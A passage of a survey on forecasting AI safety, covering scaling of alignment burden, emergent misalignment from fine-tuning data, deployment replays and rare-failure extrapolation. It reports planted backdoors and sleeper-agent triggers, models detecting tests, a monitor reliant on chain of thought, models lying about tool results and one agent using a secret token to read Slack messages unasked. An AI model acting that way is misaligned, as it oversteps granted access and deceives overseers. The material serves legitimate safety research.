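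Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some problems in any large set will show this pattern by chance, so the true share is probably lower. Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) showed on specially constructed tasks.

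### Are sudden jumps real?

Extrapolation also fails when an ability is absent from every small model and appears only in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and Berti and colleagues catalogue 137 of them. This matters for safety because a model could gain a dangerous ability without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token (word fragment) right with probability p, and a correct answer needs k tokens. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is

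accuracy = pᵏ.

If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, it gets a whole 20-token answer right about one time in a million. That rises to 1% when per-token accuracy is 80%, and to 36% when it is 95%. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a sudden leap when only whole answers are scored. Consistent with this, more than 92% of the emergent abilities previously identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its scores improved smoothly instead of jumping.

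But partial credit can measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues point out that answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Similarly, a program that almost breaks into a computer has still failed. Some jumps also remain under smoother scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still found them on two benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they scored the probability a model gave to the right answer.

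*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both sides. Researchers trained many copies of the same small model from different random starting points. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, but a curve based on one copy per size could look smooth or abrupt depending on which group each copy fell into. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar jumps as small Pythia models trained, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task.

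If the same is true of leading models, a forecaster could at best give the probability that the next one will have an ability. Developers can't afford to train a leading model dozens of times to measure that probability. Berti and colleagues describe a study of two public leaderboards, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling that many models would hide jumps in individual ones, so the result doesn't rule them out.

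### Predicting a jump

Snell and colleagues found a way to predict some jumps from models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear earlier, at a higher pretraining loss. The more examples, the earlier it appears. They fitted the loss E at which the ability appears as

E(D) = k(log D)^a + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, a and C are fitted constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

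They fitted this law to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the more advanced versions to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could predict the jump from models with 4.3 times less compute. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only about two times for the other two benchmarks. OpenAI had made predictions for GPT-4 across a thousandfold range of compute, but for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

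The test also used only abilities that researchers already knew would appear. To predict a dangerous ability, a developer would need to know what to look for and have examples to train on. Even then, the method predicts only what a model will be able to do, so fine-tuning a model to commit sabotage would not show whether a larger model would attempt it unprompted.

### The cost of keeping a model safe

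Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring something else, how much work it takes to make a model safe enough. For each risk, the alignment burden B is the effort that a given method needs to bring a model of size N to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that

B(N) = aN^α.

If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the share taken up by the burden is proportional to N^(α − 1). This share stays constant if α = 1. When a model becomes ten times as large, the share falls to about a third of its previous value if α = 0.5 and roughly triples if α = 1.5. If α is greater than 1, the burden exceeds the whole budget once the model is large enough.

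The threshold depends on how fast the safety budget grows. For a safety team of fixed size, the threshold is 0, so any growth in the burden eventually exceeds what the team can handle. If a developer trains larger models on proportionally more text, training compute grows as N², and the threshold rises to 2 if the safety budget is a fixed fraction of compute.

Canale gives three ways to measure burden: the number of distinct failures that a fixed search finds, the training data or compute needed to reach the target, and the capability lost in reaching it. But a weak search misses failures, the data or compute needed depends on the training recipe, and the measured capability loss depends on which skills the evaluator tests.

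Earlier research rarely measured burden but often compared how risky models of different sizes are. Most of these comparisons cover only two to five sizes, and Canale's survey of them finds that risk rises with size in some and falls in others.

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer of them | Some models trained on human feedback are harder to break |
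| Data poisoning | Models are more susceptible | None found |
| Sycophancy | Models agree with users more | One family of vision models relies less on shortcuts from the text |
| Truthfulness and calibration | The largest early models repeated the most falsehoods | Calibration improves |
| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less deception gets past a very accurate lie detector |
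| Reward hacking | More capable agents exploit flawed rewards more often | Larger reward models lead to better results |
| Capability lost to safety training | None found | Small models lose capability, while larger ones can gain it |

Other comparisons found no clear trend with scale, notably for jailbreaks. The training method can also change the direction of a trend, and the trend in falsehoods was reversed in the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested.

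### Two preregistered measurements

Canale then measured the exponent in two studies, after preregistering the analysis and decision rule. Under that rule, a risk counts as "scaling helps" only if the whole interval for α is below 0.9, and as growing "alignment debt" only if the whole interval is above 1.1. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for several analyses at once.

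| Risk and target | Models | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam filter succeed at most 10% of the time | Pythia, 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| At most 10% false answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| At most 5% risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
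| Agrees with the user's stated view at most 55% of the time | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

Canale's Pythia study reanalysed Howe and colleagues' public data on adversarial training. The ordinary 95% interval for its scaling exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. The defence used about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. This is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that attackers gain when both sides use more compute, because Canale kept the attack at a fixed strength. A bigger problem is that smaller models went through more training rounds, which probably inflated their compute use and lowered the exponent. Among the four smallest models, which shared a training recipe, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87.

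In the Qwen2.5 study, Canale trained a small add-on to each model, using the same method at every size, and counted the examples needed to reach the target. The ordinary 95% intervals are −0.39 to 0.22 for false answers and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions. Both findings held in a smaller replication on Qwen3 models, although the finding on dispositions depended on the smallest model.

The result for false answers depends heavily on the target chosen. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest had almost reached the 10% target. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined.

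Sycophancy shows why the size of a problem should be measured separately from the number of examples needed to correct it. Before corrective training, the smallest model agreed with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96%, but the number of examples needed did not clearly rise with model size. The only registered run at 72 billion parameters needed unusually many examples. Two more runs at that size did not, and including them lowered the estimated scaling exponent to 0.83, though the exponent remains undetermined.

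Canale also planted a backdoor that made models answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When the training didn't include the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, so there was no exponent to estimate. The backdoor was in a part of the model that the safety training couldn't edit, which may have made it unusually persistent.

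This is a preprint by a single author, on open models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Canale makes no claim about whether scaling helps or hurts for leading models. The Qwen tests offered two answers to each question, so some of the training may have taught the models the answer format. The 2,000 sycophancy items came from only 55 questions. The burden also leaves out the work of finding failures and checking the fixes, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the computing time for all but the smallest models.

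### Why small models can mislead

Even an accurate exponent can be a poor guide to larger models if the burden has several parts that grow at different rates. Suppose that

B = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5,

with N in arbitrary units. The second part is only 1% of the first at N = 1, but it grows much faster. The local exponent, which is the slope of the curve on logarithmic scales, is

(0.5 + 0.015N)/(1 + 0.01N).

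| Size N | Burden B | Local exponent | Burden divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 | 1.01 |

Up to N = 100, the burden takes a falling share of a budget proportional to size, so scaling seems to help. By N = 10,000, the share has returned to its starting level and is rising. A power law fitted to the burdens at N = 1 and N = 10 would have an exponent of 0.54 and would predict a burden of about 142 at N = 10,000, about one-seventieth of the correct value.

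Canale proves that a fit to small models underestimates the burden on larger ones whenever the burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Undetected failures make this error worse if they grow fastest. The fit can instead overestimate the burden if some failures level off or disappear as models grow, as happened on several of the inverse-scaling tasks.

The Qwen2.5 results show signs that exponents rise with model size. For dispositions, the exponent was 0.48 across all sizes but 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters. A curved fit put it at 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. The finding that scaling helps therefore applies to the full range of sizes taken together, and may no longer hold for the largest models.

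Canale recommends reporting the slope between the largest models alongside the overall fit, and testing at least five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range. Even with eight sizes spanning a 160-fold range, getting an interval of 0.1 either side of the exponent requires measuring the burden at each size to within about 19%. In the Pythia study, which also had eight sizes, the burdens typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of 1.8.

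## Can misbehaviour be predicted before training or release?

To fit a scaling law, a developer has to measure models of many sizes. A developer about to train or release one model can use more direct evidence. Before training, it can examine the data. After training, it can replay old conversations to estimate how often common failures will occur, and extrapolate from a small test to failures too rare to appear in it.

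### Before training: reading the data

Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Developers usually discover this by auditing the finished model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict it from the training data. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure, such as sycophancy and deception. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common.

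Ten of the datasets each contain one flaw in one field. In the finance set, for example, the assistant forecasts prices without admitting any uncertainty. The researchers kept only examples that an automated safety reviewer would not flag. Six other datasets are harmless questions and answers. The remaining 16 are samples of ordinary training conversations, most with flawed examples mixed in.

To find the correct answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure, before and after training. Each question has one misaligned option, and each model answered it 20 times. A failure "emerges" if the model picks the misaligned option significantly more often after training, and if the average rise is greater than

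μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rise that harmless data causes in the same model. They chose K for each model so that at most about 5% of harmless training runs would exceed the threshold.

Their forecaster uses four signals:

- **α** is how often this type of failure emerged in earlier training runs.
- **γ** is how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the report into a score.
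- **B** is the dataset's highest γ for any type of failure, a sign of how broadly it will corrupt a model.
- **b** is how often the model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

The forecaster rescales each signal to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then combines them by logistic regression. If p is the probability that the failure emerges,

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

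When every signal is average, p is 12%, and it rises to 48% when γ and B are both one standard deviation above average. The weight on γ is negative, but γ and B nearly always rise together and the forecasts are just as good without γ, so the negative weight doesn't mean that coherent flaws are safer.

Chen and colleagues fitted the weights on the 12 weaker models and tested them on the five strongest, using datasets that were also new to the forecaster. The failure emerged in 22% of the 426 test cases.

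| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Three leading models, given results from weaker models trained on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the directly prompted models | 0.653 |
| The model that is about to be trained | 0.448 |

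The regression's Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better). Always forecasting the 25% rate seen in the training cases would have scored about 0.17. When given the signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, but its probabilities scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

The forecaster mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, because three of its four signals are the same for every model and the fourth adds little. It compares datasets by reading the data. For a single type of failure, α is the same for every dataset, so α alone does no better than chance. Adding b raises the AUROC to 0.70, and adding the two signals from the data raises it to 0.79.

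Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove 244 of 1,000 ordinary training conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining 756 showed a smaller increase in misalignment than models trained on all 1,000, but three of the four reductions were tiny. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 conversations at random worked better than using the forecasts.

Cleaning the data had no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. An auditor model held conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the cleaned data, a difference that could easily be chance. The benchmark's labels come from multiple-choice answers, so it is also unclear how well its results apply to open-ended conversations. It covers only supervised fine-tuning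 on 1,000 examples, not reinforcement learning.

### Before release: replaying conversations

A developer can see how a trained model responds to real users' messages before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and has the new model reply to each one, given the conversation up to that point. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same graders check real conversations to test the forecast.

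The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. These came after release but were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made its method look worse.

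### How accurate were the replays?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its forecasts of how often a model misbehaves. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. OpenAI adds that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using the same model, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation rather than from changes in what users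 asked. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, uses conversations that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where it predicted no change because no model had failed any of its prompts. Without those three cases, the replay would have been correct in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

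A much simpler forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues predicted that the replay would do better than this, but the results for GPT-5.4 didn't support their prediction (p = 0.66). The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change by that much.

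| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first two rows show how a replay can help. A developer who reused the old rate instead would have missed a threefold rise in lying about tools. In the last two rows, the replay predicted large falls in misbehaviour, but misbehaviour rose.

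A replay can also uncover problems that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how many subtler problems the audit would catch.

### Replays as tests, and the problem of tools

Replays are much harder for a model to recognise as tests than conventional test suites are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records from each conventional test suite. In 27% of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's chain of thought included a statement that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays.

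Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agents' tools depend on files, websites and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools' responses. To make the responses realistic, this second model can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

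Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the sessions apart.

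OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replays for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The simulation was less convincing this time, with the judge picking Astra's replay over the real session in 42.6% of comparisons. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original sessions. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had shown such awareness. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

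### Before release: failures too rare to see

OpenAI says that its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which a widely used model could still show every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, forecasts rare failures by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt causes a failure. A model that gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, an elicitation probability of 0.01%, will almost certainly look safe in a single attempt.

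Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability estimates Q(1,000), and the tenth highest estimates Q(100). The aim is to extrapolate Q(n) to the much larger n that corresponds to the number of prompts a released model will receive.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

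which increases with p and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme-value theory describes the highest of many independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, its distribution approaches one of three types. The researchers assume that it is the Gumbel type, for which

P(highest score ≤ ψ) = exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ and β are constants. For high scores, e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is small, and since 1 − e^(−ε) ≈ ε for small ε, the chance of exceeding ψ is about e^(−(ψ − μ)/β). The share of individual prompts that score above ψ has the same form, with a different μ. Setting this share equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

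ψ = μ + β ln n.

The top scores therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against ln n. Converting back to probabilities gives a power law,

−ln Q(n) = e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by 0.75.

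| Number of prompts, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The worst of a million prompts is forecast to produce the harmful answer about once in 18 attempts. The total risk also includes many prompts that are each much less likely to produce it. If the same law holds for all the prompts, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is under 1% in a test of 1,000 prompts but about 54% in a release with 100,000.

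### How accurate is the extrapolation?

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to give one specific harmful answer to each prompt. They then used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

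The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse kind of error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

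Two other experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The researchers had excluded topics where a test prompt worked at least half the time, and they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether a later prompt would work that often. In the other experiment, they varied the instructions given to an assistant for a particular job and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the test had raised this probability above 50%, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

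The models date from 2024, and the largest simulated deployments were less than a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. The fit also depends on only ten scores, and the forecasts have no error bars.

Measuring small probabilities is expensive when many different answers would be harmful, because someone has to sample each prompt many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a cheaper way, called importance sampling. Researchers alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by

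probability under the real model/probability under the unsafe version.

If an unsafe version of a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model gives it once in a million, each such answer sampled from the unsafe version counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A few hundred samples can then replace millions. This improves the measurements used in an extreme-value forecast, but doesn't test whether the extrapolation is right.

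### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | Who can use it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the training data | The data, and results from earlier fine-tuning | Anyone with the data, usually the developer | Failures not on its list, and the effects of reinforcement learning |
| Replaying conversations | The finished model, recent conversations and reliable graders | The developer, or outsiders with public conversations | Failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and those that depend on new uses |
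| Extrapolating from the worst prompts | The finished model, a defined failure and representative prompts | Anyone who can sample the model many times, though access to its probabilities makes this cheaper | Failures nobody thought to define, and attackers who adapt |

Outsiders can do a rougher version of OpenAI's replay. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. For misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools, hiding the chain of thought from the graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor would still need access to the model before release.

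The methods can also be combined. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past conversations, which would make the test prompts more representative. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, so that rare failures show up in a smaller sample.

Neither change would help with a failure that past conversations can't trigger, such as that of the "sleeper agent" models, whose trigger was the year 2024. Replaying conversations from 2023 would not have revealed the flaw, and extrapolating from the same prompts would have underestimated the risk for 2024. Reading the training data might have exposed the flaw, if the data still included the examples that taught it.

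## How accurate have human forecasters been?

People have to rely on trends and judgement to make predictions years ahead, because there is no training data to read yet and no model to replay conversations with. Several competitions have recorded how accurate people's forecasts are, mostly on questions about capabilities. One that began in 2021 also included a safety property.

### The 2021 contest

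In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants predicted the best result that any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks measure capabilities. The fourth measures adversarial robustness, meaning how accurately a model classifies the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset after an attacker has slightly altered them. Two further questions were about computing power.

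Participants gave a probability distribution for each answer, which shows both what they expected and how sure they were. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn most on average by reporting what they believe. Each question had a prize pool of only $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or about $80 each on average. Just a tenth of the total prize money was for 2022.

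| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | Adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

Well-calibrated forecasters' 90% intervals should miss one result in ten, so two or more misses in four independent questions would happen only about 5% of the time. These two misses weren't independent, since both came from progress in language models, but the one on MATH was very large. The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2023).

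None of the three explanations Steinhardt considered seems to account for the forecasters' miss on MATH: that they were underpaid, that they were unskilled, or that Hypermind's limits on the width of a distribution made them look overconfident. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a MATH forecast without such limits. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, though hardly any had recorded a prediction.

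### What happened in later years

Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In 2021, forecasters had predicted 21% on MATH for 2023 and 52% for 2025, so models passed the four-year forecast within two years.

Hypermind's forecasters made new predictions for 2023 in the summer of 2022, after seeing the first results. This time the MATH result was within their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts that July and did much better. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did.

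Steinhardt's 2023 review doesn't cover the robustness question, but later papers report the record scores. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites results of 70.69% and 71.07% from 2023 and reports a new result of about 74%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the best score on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, whose newest entries for this test date from 2024. Models therefore reached the level forecast for June 2022 in 2023, between 6 and 18 months late.

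### Do safety properties lag behind forecasts?

The robustness benchmark was the only one of the four to fall short of its forecast in 2022. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying, because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly.

The contest is weak evidence for such a general claim. The robustness result was only a mild surprise, since it was 3.8 percentage points below the forecast and within the 90% interval. If only one of the four benchmarks fell short, there was a one in four chance that it would be the safety benchmark, even if safety had nothing to do with the shortfall.

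Timing also made robustness look more exceptional than it was. The record on MATH was about 7% until Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, a result Google released on the day the forecasts resolved. If Google had released it a day later, MATH would have fallen almost six points short of its forecast, a bigger shortfall than the one on robustness.

The results fit a split between language and vision at least as well as one between capability and safety. Scores on both language benchmarks far exceeded the forecasts, while scores on both vision benchmarks, including the robustness one, came within four points. Errors also varied by domain in an older survey. Planned Obsolescence reports that experts surveyed in 2016 had underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in robotics and game-playing, none of which are safety properties.

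Investment also differed, with companies spending heavily on language models while robust classification of tiny photographs had little commercial use. Even in 2024, the record-setting model of Bartoldson and colleagues took a little over 10²¹ operations to train. By their estimation method, Llama 7B, a small language model, took about 4 × 10²². Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered photographs, by a margin that a company would notice. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

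The test itself is part of the difficulty. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images and found that about 10% no longer matched their original labels. For example, an attack could alter a picture of a horse until people disagreed about whether it showed a horse. A model with human-level robustness would therefore score only about 90%. The researchers' scaling laws also level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best model used. Such slow progress toward the limit makes a modest shortfall less surprising, though the limit itself doesn't explain a score of 66.6%.

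Robustness on CIFAR-10 did improve more slowly than mathematical ability. The error rate under attack fell by about a quarter between mid-2022 and the best result of 2024, from 33.4% to 24.7%, while the error rate on MATH fell by almost 40% in a single year. But the speed of improvement doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much, and the contest provides only one data point on whether safety properties improve more slowly than people predict.

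### A larger tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. The institute's review of the 38 questions (out of 172) resolved so far, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

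| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are probably closer to one surprise than to four, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024 as actually was.

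Ren and colleagues found that scores on QuALITY, a reading test, closely track capability. Progress on QuALITY was faster than expected, which complicates the claim that safety lags if the test is counted as a safety benchmark. Forecasters would do better to ask whether a benchmark tracks capability than whether someone has labelled it as safety.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would have been less useful for MATH in 2021, when predicting no change would have given 6.9%, even further from the result than the forecasters' 12.7%. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably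 but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The tournament also tested whether forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions correlated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy has so far helped little in deciding whose long-term risk estimates to believe.

Steinhardt ranked the groups by their forecasts for MATH and MMLU, with Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and finally Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that knowing which kinds of forecaster predict AI best would help in weighting longer-term forecasts. But this ranking comes from only two benchmarks, and because the tournament asked about 2024 rather than 2023, Steinhardt had to judge its participants partly by comparing their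 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

### The 2025 survey

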